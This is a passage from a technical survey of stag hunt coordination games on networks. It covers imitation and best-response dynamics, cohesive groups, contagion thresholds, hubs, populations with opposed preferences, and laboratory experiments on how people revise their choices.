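| Players observe more people than they might play | 74.7% | 39.0% |
| The ring has more than (k + 1)² players | 93.6% | 51.3% |
| Both | 99.2% | 51.1% |

Efficiency fell when players played more people or played the same people more often. When players observed no further than they played, the population spent 26.4% of the time in the efficient state if they played every neighbour in every round, and 51.7% if they played only a random selection. With more games per round, a player's average payoff is closer to its expected value given the local mix of strategies, so fewer stag hunters earn high payoffs by luck.

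The finding that more neighbours make the efficient outcome less likely only seems to conflict with the 2006 result, because the simulated rings are short. The condition N > k² allows only four neighbours on a ring of 20 to 36 players and four or six on one of 37 to 60, while the simulated players could have far more. The size conditions are also sufficient rather than necessary. In more than 100,000 further simulations, *Imitation, network size, and efficiency* found that the efficient outcome often prevails on rings that violate the 2006 condition, and that its share falls gradually as the violation grows.

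### Playing strangers, watching neighbours

Khan (2013), in *Coordination under global random interaction and local imitation*, studied the opposite arrangement. In each round, players are paired at random from the whole population. Each player then sees only the results of their neighbours on a fixed network and copies the best-paid neighbour. Khan's examples include workers whom employers pick in pairs and people deciding whether to be punctual.

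All-stag is stochastically stable on every connected network of at least six players, even if hare is risk-dominant. If two players who take up stag by mistake happen to meet, they earn the maximum of 1 and their neighbours copy them. With enough lucky pairings, stag then spreads from neighbour to neighbour through the whole population. Robson and Vega-Redondo's result for random matching also depends on lucky pairings, but their players could see everyone.

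But limited observation can make all-hare stable too. In one example, ten players stand in a line and see only those next to them. Suppose all of them hunt stag until players 2 and 3 switch to hare by mistake. If they are paired with players 1 and 4, those two earn nothing. Player 1 sees only player 2, who did better, and switches to hare. If chance keeps pairing the stag hunters nearest the boundary with hare hunters, hare can spread along the whole line. Two mistakes are then enough to move the players from all-stag to all-hare, just as two are enough to move them back.

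Khan gives two conditions that rule this out, either of which is sufficient:

- Everyone observes at least four others.
- Everyone observes the same number of others.

The first condition works because two mistaken hare hunters affect at most four payoffs, their own and their partners'. Anyone who sees at least five results, including his own, therefore sees a stag hunter who earned 1. If some players observe only three others, two mistakes can again lead from all-stag to all-hare, as on a network of twelve players where eight observe four others and four observe three.

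### When the opponent is the only model

Imitation does not always help stag. In *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Campigotto, 2021), a player compares his payoff with that of the opponent he has just met, and may copy the opponent if the opponent earned more. Copying changes nothing when both players use the same strategy. When a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter gets S and the hare hunter gets T. Since T is larger than S in every stag hunt, only the stag hunter ever switches.

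Bilancini and colleagues call a strategy supreme if it always earns more than an opponent who plays something else. They prove that a supreme strategy takes over from any mix in which someone uses it. If players meet at random and copy with a probability proportional to the payoff gap, the share of stag hunters follows

dx/dt = −(T − S) · x(1 − x).

R and P do not appear, so the direction of change does not depend on the efficiency of all-stag or on risk dominance, and there is no tipping point. Even at h = 0.1, where stag is efficient and strongly risk-dominant, hare spreads to everyone in this model from a single hare hunter in a thousand.

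Stag still disappears when stag hunters cluster and mostly meet each other, but it declines more slowly because there are fewer mixed pairs. Hare also still wins if players use any other revision rule up to half of the time, as long as they always copy a better-paid opponent the rest of the time.

The result differs from that on the square grid because different games count. On the grid, the stag hunter at the boundary also earned nothing from the hare hunter opposite, but his three games with other stag hunters brought his total to 3. Hauert and Miękisz's well-mixed model, where the competitor is one of k partners, lies between these cases. With k = 1, the competitor is the only partner and stag has no chance, as in Bilancini and colleagues' model.

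Bilancini and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why death-birth updating favours cooperation on networks and birth-death updating does not, since competitors under birth-death also play each other. The parallel is only partial, because players under birth-death add up payoffs from all their neighbours, so stag can still win.

What decides in all these models is whether a hare hunter can see a stag hunter whose payoff comes mainly from other stag hunters. That depends on three details of the rule, shown here for h = 0.6:

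| Whom one plays | Whose results one sees | Payoff compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One opponent | That opponent's | From that game | Hare wins from any mix |
| Everyone | Everyone's | Sum of all games | Stag needs more than 60% at the start |
| All neighbours | The same neighbours' | Sum of all games | Stag can spread from a minority on some lattices |
| All neighbours | Neighbours' and some beyond | Sum of all games | Stag wins in the long run on large enough rings |
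| One random stranger | At least four neighbours' | From that game | Stag wins in the long run |

Adding up payoffs matters because one hare-hunting neighbour then spoils only one of a stag hunter's k games. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2010), in *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures*, studied minimum-effort games on networks, in which the least effort determines what everyone in a group can achieve. With two players and two levels of effort, this is the stag hunt. But if the group is a player's whole neighbourhood, a single lazy neighbour spoils the result of his hard work. If players see only those they interact with, every hard worker whom a lazy player sees has that lazy player as a neighbour, and so earns less than he does. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer find that imitation then leads to inefficient conventions on every network. If players can see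 further, the efficient convention prevails in the long run under a mild condition on the network.

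## Uneven networks, closed groups and opposed preferences

Every player had the same number of neighbours in most of the networks so far, and all players agreed on which outcome was best. Real networks contain tight circles of friends and a few people whom everybody knows, and people who need to coordinate often prefer different outcomes. Any of these features can create more than two stable outcomes, or make the result depend on which players hunt stag at the start as well as how many.

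### Groups that keep their own convention

Under best response, a group can hunt stag indefinitely, whatever outsiders do, if at least a share h of each member's neighbours are also in the group. For a group of hare hunters, the required share is 1 − h. The economist Stephen Morris analysed such groups, which game theorists call cohesive, in 2000. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) gives the same conditions for links of unequal strength, replacing the share of neighbours with the share of a player's total link strength that stays inside the group.

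Ten players form two groups of five, with h = 0.6. Everyone is a neighbour of everyone else in their group, and a single link joins one member of each group. The first group hunts stag and the second hunts hare. The two linked players have four of their five neighbours inside their own group, a share of 0.8, and the other eight have no outside neighbours. A group needs a share of 0.6 to keep hunting stag and 0.4 to keep hunting hare, so neither group changes. The linked stag hunter earns 4 and would earn 3 from hare, while the linked hare hunter earns 3 and would earn 1 from stag.

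Of the 1,024 possible arrangements of stag and hare, only those in which each group is uniform are equilibria:

| | Total payoff | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups hunt stag | 42 | −4.2 |
| One group hunts stag, the other hare | 32.6 | −2.6 |
| Both groups hunt hare | 25.2 | 0 |

The top row is the most efficient outcome. The bottom row is the risk-dominant one, and it has the highest potential, so logit response with vanishing noise would lead there. The mixed outcome ranks second on both measures, yet a population that starts there stays there, and the same is true for any h between 0.2 and 0.8.

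Once one group hunts stag and the other hunts hare, only mistakes can change what either group does. Two mistakes can switch the stag group to hare, but it takes three to switch the hare group to stag, so if mistakes are rare but never stop, both groups hunt hare in the long run. Because hare is risk-dominant, a hare group also doesn't need to be as closed as a stag group to survive. At h = 0.6, a hare group would survive even if every member had as many neighbours outside the group as inside, but a stag group might not.

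The position of the first stag hunters also matters. Suppose four of the ten players (40%) hunt stag at the start. If all four are in the same group, the fifth member joins them and the group hunts stag from then on. If there are two in each group, each has too few stag-hunting neighbours, and all four switch to hare.

### How far a small group can spread

Cohesive groups also explain where a spreading strategy stops. Morris defined the contagion threshold of an infinite network as the highest h at which stag can spread by best response from some finite group to everyone. It varies with the network:

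| Network | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|
| Line, two neighbours each | 1/2 |
| Square grid with diagonals, eight neighbours | 3/8 |
| Square grid, four neighbours | 1/4 |
| Tree, k neighbours | 1/k |

On the square grid with h above 1/4, the players outside any rectangle drawn around the initial stag hunters are a cohesive group of hare hunters, since each has at most one of his four neighbours inside the rectangle. If diagonal neighbours also count, a player just outside the rectangle can have three of his eight neighbours inside.

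Morris proved that no network has a threshold above 1/2. If h is above 1/2, anyone who switches to stag has more stag-hunting neighbours than hare-hunting ones, so each switch reduces the number of links between stag hunters and hare hunters. A finite group of stag hunters starts with a finite number of these links, so its expansion must end, even if no stag hunter ever switches back to hare.

A strategy can therefore spread from a finite group by best response only if it is risk-dominant or the two strategies are tied, but risk dominance is not enough. At h = 0.6 hare is risk-dominant, and a player needs 40% of his neighbours to hunt hare before he joins them. A finite group of hare hunters can take over the line, but neither of the two grids. (Hare hunters scattered at random over the infinite square grid do take it over, because separate clusters help each other grow.)

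On a large random graph with unequal degrees, the players who can start a cascade of stag hunting are those for whom one stag-hunting neighbour is enough, which means those with no more than 1/h neighbours. Dall'Asta calls them pivotal and credits the sociologist Duncan Watts with the condition for a cascade. If p(k) is the share of players with k neighbours and z is the average degree, a single stag hunter can set off a large cascade if

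Σ k(k − 1)p(k)/z > 1,

where the sum covers only the pivotal players. The left side is the average number of further pivotal players that each new stag hunter recruits. Well-connected players are easier to reach but harder to persuade. At h = 0.18, players with up to five neighbours are pivotal. If links are placed completely at random, the sum is about 1.3 when players have five neighbours on average, 0.9 when they have six and 0.1 when they have ten, so adding links stops the cascade.

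At h = 0.6, the only pivotal players for stag are those with one neighbour, so they cannot spread it any further. Hare does little better, since one hare-hunting neighbour is enough to make a player switch only if that player has at most two neighbours. Neither strategy can take over such a network from a single player, and both uniform states resist small disturbances.

### Mixtures that survive on random graphs

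Dall'Asta's calculations for random regular graphs show that the many mixed equilibria between all-hare and all-stag can cover different ranges. With three neighbours per player and h = 0.4, there are equilibria at every share of stag hunters from 0 to 1. With four neighbours and h = 0.35, there are mixed equilibria only up to a certain share of stag hunters, and the only equilibrium above that is all-stag.

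The difference depends on how many neighbours must share a player's strategy for him to keep it. With three neighbours and h = 0.4, a player follows the majority of his neighbours. Any closed loop of players who share a strategy can keep it, since two of each player's three neighbours share it. With four neighbours and h = 0.35, a loop of stag hunters still survives, but each hare hunter now needs three hare-hunting neighbours. A small group on a random graph has far too few internal links for that, because short loops are rare. Hare hunters therefore either remain a large part of the population or disappear.

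At h = 0.6 with four neighbours, the roles are reversed. Hare can survive on a single loop, while stag can survive only in a large group. Risk dominance determines which strategy can survive as a small minority, but not which uniform state the population reaches here.

Dall'Asta studies players who each have four neighbours and revise by best response from a random start, with h = 0.35. He finds that a low starting share of stag hunters leads to one of the mixed equilibria. The final share of stag hunters rises with the starting share until, at a critical point, it jumps to 100%.

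On a ring of fully connected groups, the jump is replaced by a gradual rise, because each group has its own tipping point. Suppose h = 0.3. If one ignores the few links between groups, the share of players who end up hunting stag is roughly:

| Share hunting stag at the start | Groups of 10 | Groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 14% |
| 35% | 66% | 86% |

Small groups differ widely in their starting mix by chance, so many of them go against the overall trend. In large groups, the starting mix is close to the overall share, and the outcome approaches the single threshold of a well-mixed population. Dall'Asta's simulations with 10,000 players in groups of 10, 40 and 100 show the same pattern, with a steeper transition in larger groups.

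### Hubs

Under best response, hubs (players with far more neighbours than most) need more stag-hunting neighbours before they switch to stag. At h = 0.3, a player with three neighbours switches if one of them hunts stag, but a player with fifty needs fifteen. Dall'Asta accordingly finds that in equilibria with few stag hunters, most of them have few neighbours. A hub that hunted stag would also be likely to set off a cascade among its less connected neighbours, and stag would then no longer be rare.

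Compared with random graphs of the same size and average degree, networks with hubs have more mixed equilibria, covering a wider range of stag shares. The change to all-stag is also less sharp, since it can happen over an interval of starting shares. Dall'Asta concludes that hubs can trigger efficient coordination but don't consistently favour it, and that they make the outcome harder to predict. In simulations at h = 0.55, where hare is risk-dominant, hare took over quickly on every network tested if few players hunted stag at the start. If at least half did, networks with hubs could settle into a wider range of mixtures in which most players hunted stag.

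Hubs play a different role under imitation, because a player who adds up payoffs from many games can look successful whatever he does. At h = 0.6, a hare hunter with 17 neighbours earns 10.2, which is more than anyone with ten neighbours or fewer can earn. If he hunts stag instead and only five of his neighbours do, he earns 5, which is less than half of what hare would earn him but still more than the 4.8 earned by a hare hunter with eight neighbours.

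*Consensus and Information Cascades in Game-Theoretic Imitation Dynamics* (Griffin, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2019) studies this effect on the Karate Club network, which records friendships among the 34 members of a club that later split in two. The two main hubs have 16 and 17 neighbours, and no other member has more than 12. Each player uses the first of two strategies with some probability and shifts that probability towards those of neighbours with higher payoffs. In the game used for the calculations, two players each receive 2 if they coordinate on the first strategy, 1 if they coordinate on the second, and −1 if they mismatch. The first strategy is therefore efficient and risk-dominant, and its tipping point in a well-mixed population is 0.4.

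If both hubs start committed to the first strategy and all the other players start with a probability above 5/6 of playing it, everyone always ends up adopting it. Under that condition the hubs always earn more than 24, the most that a player with twelve neighbours can get. The condition is conservative, and simulations suggested a much larger basin of attraction. In one run with both hubs committed to the second strategy, everyone adopted it although it is worse on both criteria. In another, the players settled without agreeing on a strategy.

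For the second strategy, Griffin and colleagues guarantee the result for starting probabilities up to about 0.42, but their calculation omits the payoff of 12 that a player with twelve neighbours could earn if all of them used that strategy. With this payoff included, the same method guarantees the result only for starting probabilities below 1/8.

The power of hubs in this model depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Subtracting 0.8 from every payoff in the h = 0.6 game changes no best reply, but a hare hunter with 17 neighbours now earns −3.4 and one with two neighbours earns −0.4, so the hub is now the one that copies. If players compared average payoffs per game, neither the hubs' power nor this reversal would arise.

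The first adopters' position also mattered in a model of fads by Griffin and colleagues, in which the benefit of a new strategy fades with time. Across 20 random networks with pronounced hubs and 100 players each, the first adopter's number of neighbours explained 48% of the variation in how far the fad spread.

### Communities with different numbers of neighbours

Under weak selection, an equation can also describe some uneven networks. Cassese considers a network of large communities, each with its own degree and few links to the others. The local-competition term m of the regular-graph equation becomes an average over the communities, weighted by their size. For the simple stag hunt, this makes the tipping point the weighted average of the communities' tipping points.

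Suppose half of the players have three neighbours, the other half have ten, and h = 0.6:

| | Three neighbours | Ten neighbours | Both communities together | Regular-graph formula at the average degree (6.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Death-birth | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The sparse community has more influence than its contribution to the average degree suggests, because m shrinks quickly as the number of neighbours grows. In this example, uneven degrees therefore help stag under death-birth updating and hurt it under birth-death updating.

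Cassese applies the equation to Ohtsuki and Nowak's coordination game with S = 0, T = 1 and P = 2, where the efficient strategy is never risk-dominant. Under death-birth updating, that strategy has the larger basin on a regular graph if R exceeds 2.5 with three neighbours, or 2.67 with five. For a network divided equally between two such communities, the equation gives a threshold of about 2.56. Cassese's simpler condition, which is sufficient but not necessary, is that R exceed the average of the two separate thresholds, 2.58. At R = 2.6, the efficient strategy has the larger basin on the joined network, but if the communities were separate it would have the larger basin only in the one with three neighbours. Under proportional imitation, the threshold for the joined network is about 2.70.

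The equation tracks only the overall share of stag hunters, so it cannot represent one community hunting stag while the other hunts hare. In the example with three and ten neighbours, suppose half of each community hunts stag at the start, under death-birth updating. The equation predicts that stag takes over, since 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.45. But if the communities were completely separate, stag would win in the sparse one and hare in the dense one. The prediction therefore holds only if copying between the communities keeps their shares of stag hunters similar, and the fewer links there are between them, the weaker selection must be. Cassese's simulations suggest that the equation also works fairly well for networks with the same mix of degrees but no such communities, though there is no proof.

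### Two populations that want different things

In all these cases the players agree that stag is best. Helbing and Johansson (2010), in *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions*, instead consider two populations that prefer different behaviours. Their example is a beach where some visitors like to wear swimsuits and others like to be naked, but both would rather match the people they meet. The model has no network, so anyone can meet anyone, but players copy only members of their own population.

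Population 1 prefers behaviour 1 and population 2 prefers behaviour 2, so each population's "stag" is the other's "hare". Helbing and Johansson summarise the payoffs with two numbers:

- C = R − T is what a player gains by choosing his preferred behaviour when his partner does the same.
- B = S − P is what he gains by choosing it when his partner does not.

In a stag hunt C is positive and B is negative. In the simple version, B = −h and C = 1 − h.

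Let p be the share of population 1 that uses behaviour 1, and q the share of population 2 that uses behaviour 2. A further number, f, measures the power of population 1, which can simply be its share of all players. A randomly met partner then uses behaviour 1 with probability

y = fp + (1 − f)(1 − q),

and for the simple stag hunt the equations reduce to

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(y − h)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − h − y).

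Population 1 moves towards its preferred behaviour if y is above h, and population 2 moves towards its own if y is below 1 − h. A mixture in both populations can stay constant only if y equals both h and 1 − h, which requires h = 1/2. Helbing and Johansson (2009) show in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Populations with Conflicting Interactions* that, in general, interior stationary points exist only if |B| = C. In that case, these points form a line and are unstable. For any other payoffs, at least one population is completely uniform at every stationary point.

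The four states in which both populations are uniform are always stationary, but not always stable:

| State | Stable if |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses behaviour 1 | always |
| Everyone uses behaviour 2 | always |
| Each population uses its own preferred behaviour | h < f < 1 − h |
| Each population uses the other's preferred behaviour | 1 − h < f < h |

The unstable points that separate the basins now lie on the boundary. With h = 0.6 and f = 0.8, one of them has all of population 2 and 75% of population 1 using their preferred behaviours. So if almost all of the weaker population starts with its preferred behaviour, the stronger one must start with about three quarters of its members using behaviour 1 to impose it. If the two populations are equally strong, the point that repels in every direction moves to the corner where everyone uses their own population's preferred behaviour.

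This happens only because players meet members of both populations. If the two populations never met, each would keep the ordinary tipping point. If players met only members of the other population, the dynamics would have an interior stationary point at p = q = 1 − h, and the two populations would always end up behaving the same way.

### Why risk dominance is not sufficient there

Helbing and Johansson conclude that risk dominance is "not sufficient" to understand games between such populations. They call a strategy risk dominant if it has the better worst case. By that definition, hare is risk dominant in the simple stag hunt for every h, even when stag is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. Their conclusion also holds under the usual definition.

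When h = 1/3 and f = 0.8, each population's preferred behaviour is both efficient and risk-dominant for its members, so by either criterion each population should use its own preferred behaviour. The state in which both populations do so is unstable, because 0.8 lies outside the range from 1/3 to 2/3. One population must give up its preferred behaviour, and neither criterion determines which one.

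The early trend can also be misleading. If half of each population starts with its preferred behaviour, y is 0.5, and both preferred behaviours spread at first. The stronger population has more effect on y, which rises above 2/3. Population 2 then abandons its preferred behaviour, and everyone ends up with behaviour 1.

The weaker population no longer has a tipping point of its own. As f approaches 1, population 1 behaves like a single population with its tipping point at h, and the tiny population 2 adapts to it whatever its own starting mix. If h = 0.6 and 55% of population 1 starts with behaviour 1, population 1 abandons behaviour 1 and population 2 gets the outcome it prefers.

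Risk dominance still restricts which uncoordinated state can last. The populations can each keep their preferred behaviour only if h is below 1/2, and can each settle on the other's preferred behaviour only if h is above 1/2. In both cases, they must also be similarly powerful. In the beach example, let b be the benefit of doing what one likes and c the larger benefit of matching one's partner. Separate customs are stable only if the difference in power between the populations, as a share of their total power, is less than b/c.

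Pressure to conform narrows this range. If a mismatch lowers each player's payoff by an extra δ, the effective value of h becomes (h + δ)/(1 + 2δ), which is closer to 1/2. For h = 1/3 and f = 0.6, separate customs are stable when δ = 0, but only a common behaviour is stable once δ exceeds 1/3.

On a regular graph, a single population can lose its interior tipping point for some values of h, and one uniform state then attracts every mixed population. With two opposed populations, the interior point disappears for every h except 1/2, but at least two stable outcomes always remain. Which one is reached still depends on the starting mix. The boundary between them is a curve in the (p, q) plane, so no single share of players can serve as the tipping point.

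## Experiments with people on networks

The outcome on a network depends on the update rule, so predicting what people will do requires knowing how they revise their choices. Laboratory experiments give some evidence on this. Typically, up to 20 students sit at separate computers, a program matches them, and they earn money according to their payoffs. This section starts with experiments without a network, because people often hunt stag in those too.

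### Random pairs

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier experiments in which 970 people played stag hunts with changing partners, without talking beforehand. The experiments used 18 sets of payoffs, with tipping points between 1/3 and 7/8. Hare was risk-dominant in 14 of these games and stag in two. By the eighth round, most people hunted stag in the two games where it was risk-dominant. In the other games, the share of people hunting stag ranged from 0% to 100% across sessions.

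In their own experiment, 70 students played 16 games side by side for 15 rounds and never met the same partner twice. R was 90 and P was 60 in every game, while S and T varied. (In half of the games T is below P, so these are not stag hunts as defined here, but they have the same two strict equilibria.) Six of the games show the range of results:

| T | S | Tipping point | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 15 |
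|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 0.43 | 63% | 57% |
| 65 | 40 | 0.44 | 73% | 84% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 65 | 10 | 0.67 | 44% | 10% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |

Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to hunt stag. The averages from the 16 games fit risk dominance better than that conclusion suggests. Seven of the eight games in which stag is risk-dominant ended with a majority hunting stag, and none of the other eight did. The variation within a single game is stronger evidence against risk dominance. In the game with T = 25 and S = 10, one session rose above 90% stag and another fell below 20%. In the game with T = 65 and S = 20, hare is risk-dominant, and only 20% hunted stag when the game was one of 16. But when 68 other students played only that game, stag hunting rose to a high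 level.

The tipping point predicts the direction of change fairly well. In 13 of the 16 games, the share of stag hunters rose if it started above the tipping point and fell if it started below. In the other three, it started above the tipping point but fell. Attitudes to risk do not seem to explain the results. Another 70 students behaved almost identically when their points determined their chance of winning a fixed prize, which should make people indifferent to risk.

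People also respond to differences in efficiency between games with the same best replies. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) combines ten experiments with 182 sessions, including two games from Kendall (2022). In both games R − T is 11 and P − S is 13, so the tipping point is 0.54. But two stag hunters earn only 1 point more than two hare hunters in the first game, and 71 points more in the second. After 75 rounds, 50% hunted stag in the first game and 88% in the second. Real players therefore seem to violate best-reply invariance, an axiom Harsanyi and Selten used to derive risk dominance. The evidence is thin, however, because each game had only four sessions, and those of the first game ranged from almost all hare to all stag.

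Silva proposes a predictor that weighs the efficiency gain from stag, R − P, against its risk disadvantage, T + P − R − S. The structure coefficient σ weighs the same two quantities on a graph. Across the ten experiments, the predictor did better than the size of stag's basin. Since efficiency matters to people even without a network, stag winning on a network is not evidence that the network helped. To show that it did, an experiment has to compare networks with each other or with random pairs.

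Silva's collection covers games in which hare is risk-dominant. On average, 61% of players hunted stag in the first round and 37% in the last. Any network experiment that stops after a few rounds may therefore be recording people's initial optimism.

### Rings and square grids

Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000), in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, the working-paper version of an article published in 2002, compared small groups, rings and a square grid. Each participant made one choice per round against all neighbours and earned the average payoff. With R = 90, S = 10, T = 60 and P = 80, the tipping point is 0.7. (T is again below P.) Participants knew how many neighbours they had, but not the shape of the network. Eight populations played 20 rounds on each structure:

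| Structure | Players | Neighbours each | Hare, round 1 | Hare, all rounds | Reached all-stag | Reached all-hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed group | 3 | 2 | 25% | 12% | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Ring | 8 | 2 | 31% | 28% | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Ring | 16 | 4 | 47% | 34% | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Square grid | 16 | 4 | 51% | 61% | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The ring in which each player has two neighbours directly tests Ellison's prediction that hare spreads from almost any start, but four of the eight rings reached all-stag and stayed there. The short length of the sessions does not explain this well, because Ellison's mechanism needs only a few revisions per player on such a small ring.

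Individual choices help explain why the prediction failed. A stag hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour was predicted always to switch to hare, but did so only 20% of the time. A hare hunter with one stag-hunting neighbour was predicted never to switch to stag, but did so 18% of the time. The boundary between a block of stag hunters and a block of hare hunters was therefore about equally likely to move in either direction. These percentages pool all participants and rounds, so some people who did not switch may have preferred one strategy throughout.

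A second version of the ring kept the same best responses but paid each player according to the worst result with any neighbour. A stag hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour loses 50 points by not switching, compared with 20 in the first version. At the boundary, stag hunters now switched 34% of the time and hare hunters 13%. Hare made up 75% of all choices, and all eight rings reached all-hare at some point. People therefore departed from the best response less often when doing so lost them more points, as logit response predicts but a model with equally likely mistakes does not.

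Closed groups of three, by contrast, mostly reached all-stag quickly under both payoff rules. This suggests that links to outsiders make stag harder to sustain. But group size may also explain the difference, since three people in a closed group are more likely than eight in a ring to start with the same choice.

The comparison between the grid and the ring with four neighbours is cleaner, because participants in both received identical instructions. Hare was nearly twice as common on the grid over the 20 rounds, although first-round choices did not differ significantly. Best responders should have moved towards hare on both networks, since about half of the players started with stag and a player prefers stag only when at least three of the four neighbours hunt it. On the grid, they could also have settled into a mixed equilibrium with 8 or 12 stag hunters arranged in bands, but no population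 did.

Berninghaus and colleagues offer an explanation based on how often neighbours change their choices, rather than on efficiency or risk dominance. People who had seen their neighbours change more often were more likely to choose hare, and a grid produces more changes than a ring. In simulations with the same decision rule on both networks, players changed their choices 50% of the time on the grid and 27% on the ring. The participants changed less often than the simulated players, but they also changed more on the grid (14.1%) than on the ring (10.9%).

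A 4 × 4 grid of players with opposite edges joined is too small to test the results about large lattices. A 2 × 2 block covers a quarter of it, and there is no room for a cluster to form far away and later spread to the rest of the grid.

Kene Boun My, Marc Willinger and Anthony Ziegelmeyer compared a ring of eight players with a group in which everyone played everyone else, using three sets of payoffs. *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) reports that the ring ended in hare more often than the group did, especially when stag's basin was small, but still often ended in all-stag. Stag was the most common choice in the first round, and first-round choices strongly influenced the final outcome.

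### Shortcuts and cliques

Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, tested whether the longer-range structure of the network matters. Eighteen people played about 80 rounds, each with four neighbours on average. The local network was a ring, and the small-world network was a ring with some links redirected to distant players. Stag was the more common outcome on the local, random and small-world networks, and it was significantly more common on the small-world network than on the other two.

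Cassar attributes this to the combination of high clustering and short paths. Clustering alone cannot explain it, since the ring has at least as many triangles. The experiment had only ten runs across the three network types, and Antonioni and colleagues consider the differences small and doubt that they are statistically significant.

They designed their own experiment to give topology the best possible chance to affect play. Each of the four sessions had 20 participants, each with five neighbours. On the random network, a player's neighbours were scattered. On the cliquish network, the players formed four groups of five, with each player linked to everyone else in the group and to one outsider. The payoffs were R = 5, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 3, which give the same tipping point as Cassar's game, 2/3. Simulations with best responders had suggested that these payoffs would produce a large difference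 between the two networks.

The experiment tests whether cohesive groups can maintain their own convention. Each player has five neighbours and prefers stag if at least four of them hunt stag, and hare if at least two hunt hare. In the cliquish network, four of a player's neighbours belong to the same clique, so either convention can survive there whatever outsiders do. In simulations where players best-responded to their neighbours and 85% began by hunting stag, the random network ended up with about 31% fewer stag hunters than the cliquish one.

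The participants also started at about 85% stag, but the two kinds of network then hardly differed, and nearly everyone soon hunted stag on both. Of the eight cliquish networks, four ended with every clique firmly hunting stag. Two ended with at least one stag clique and at least one hare clique, as the theory of cohesive groups allows, and two had cliques that never settled.

Starting with 85% of players hunting stag makes best response hard to test. If the stag hunters are placed at random, about 84% of players have at least four stag-hunting neighbours, so best responders begin almost exactly at their tipping point, and small differences determine whether they move towards stag or hare. The 85% start also left few hare hunters to form a clique of their own. In each session, the same people played all four networks in turn, 30 rounds on each, and carried their experience from one to the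 next, so the eight cliquish networks are not independent trials.

*Equilibrium selection in network coordination games* also found that the network did not affect how likely inexperienced groups were to reach the efficient equilibrium. Experienced groups coordinated on that equilibrium. But each network had only six players, so almost everyone was close to everyone else, and in most runs the participants could see all the others' choices.

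### Not knowing the network

Participants in most of these experiments knew little about the network beyond their own neighbours. *Experimental Games on Networks* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2014) varied how much its participants knew. In its game, an inactive player earns 50 and an active player earns 33.33 for each active neighbour. Being active corresponds to hunting stag, but it earns more than being inactive once two neighbours are active, however many neighbours the player has. Well-connected players are therefore easier to persuade to be active, unlike in the ordinary stag hunt.

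In the first set of experiments, groups of five played 40 rounds on one of three networks. A computer drew the network and everyone's position afresh each round. Only one network had an equilibrium with any active players, namely three who were all linked to each other. Participants played this efficient equilibrium when they knew they were on that network, but the safe equilibrium prevailed when they knew only how many neighbours they had and that the network had an 80% chance of being drawn.

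Charness and colleagues ran two more sessions, in which the chance was 95%, to test whether uncertainty itself was responsible. They conclude that even a little uncertainty about the network helps push players towards the safe choice. The theory of global games predicts a similar effect from a little uncertainty about payoffs, but through a different mechanism.

Later treatments used five-player networks with an extra link and networks of 20 players. People were more active when the network had more links or more clustering, and when they had more neighbours themselves. Two of the five-player networks had the same average number of links but clustering coefficients of 0.5 and 0, which separates the effect of clustering from that of the number of links. This result, unlike that of Antonioni and colleagues, supports the idea that triangles help the efficient outcome.

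Participants in the experiment by Charness and colleagues changed positions in the network every round. They had to work out a good choice for whichever position they were given, and no cluster of players using the same strategy could grow from one round to the next. The results are therefore about how people choose between equilibria, and they don't test the lattice theory of how a strategy spreads.

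### Hubs, opposed preferences and chosen neighbours

Kovarik, Mengel and Romero (2010), in *(Anti-) Coordination in Networks*, varied how unequal the players' numbers of neighbours were. Coordination succeeded more often on the more unequal networks, and the best-connected player usually got their preferred equilibrium. This agrees with the models in which hubs influence everyone else, but the players in this experiment wanted different things, so it doesn't show whether a hub in a stag hunt can bring the others to an outcome they all prefer.

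*An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games* (2019) also studied opposed preferences, with 240 participants. Computer models predicted their behaviour better on less random networks. So predictions may be most reliable on the regular structures that are also easiest to analyse.

All these networks were fixed. In *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* (2021), players could choose their neighbours, and more of them hunted stag as a result. Stag hunters excluded hare hunters, who then switched to stag and were let back in. Few exclusions happened, though, which suggests that the possibility of exclusion was often enough to make players hunt stag.

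Among more recent work, *Local Signals, Global Stakes* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2025) comes closest to addressing frozen clusters. Participants had a common goal but received unreliable information about the correct action and could share it only locally. In larger networks with fewer local connections, they agreed on the correct action less often, and small, persistent groups of mistaken players formed. The experiment does not bear on risk dominance, however, because these players disagreed about the facts and had no safe option like the hare.

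### How people revise their choices

Antonioni and colleagues estimated the rule their participants followed. A best responder with five neighbours always hunts hare when three of them hunt stag and always hunts stag when four do. Among the participants, they estimated that going from three stag-hunting neighbours to four raised the probability of hunting stag by only about 11 percentage points on the random network and 15 on the cliquish one. Having hunted stag in the previous round raised it by 57 and 50 points respectively. When they simulated players with the estimated rule, the difference between the two networks disappeared, as it had in the laboratory.

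They therefore reject pure best response. Cassar used a similar game and found that both best response and inertia help explain choices. The two findings are compatible if people tend towards the best response but often repeat their previous choice.

The data of Berninghaus and colleagues show the same pattern, with a bias towards stag. On the ring with four neighbours, a best responder hunts hare if at least two neighbours do:

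| Hare-hunting neighbours in the previous round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Stag | Stag | Hare | Hare | Hare |
| Participants who chose hare | 2% | 9% | 53% | 88% | 97% |

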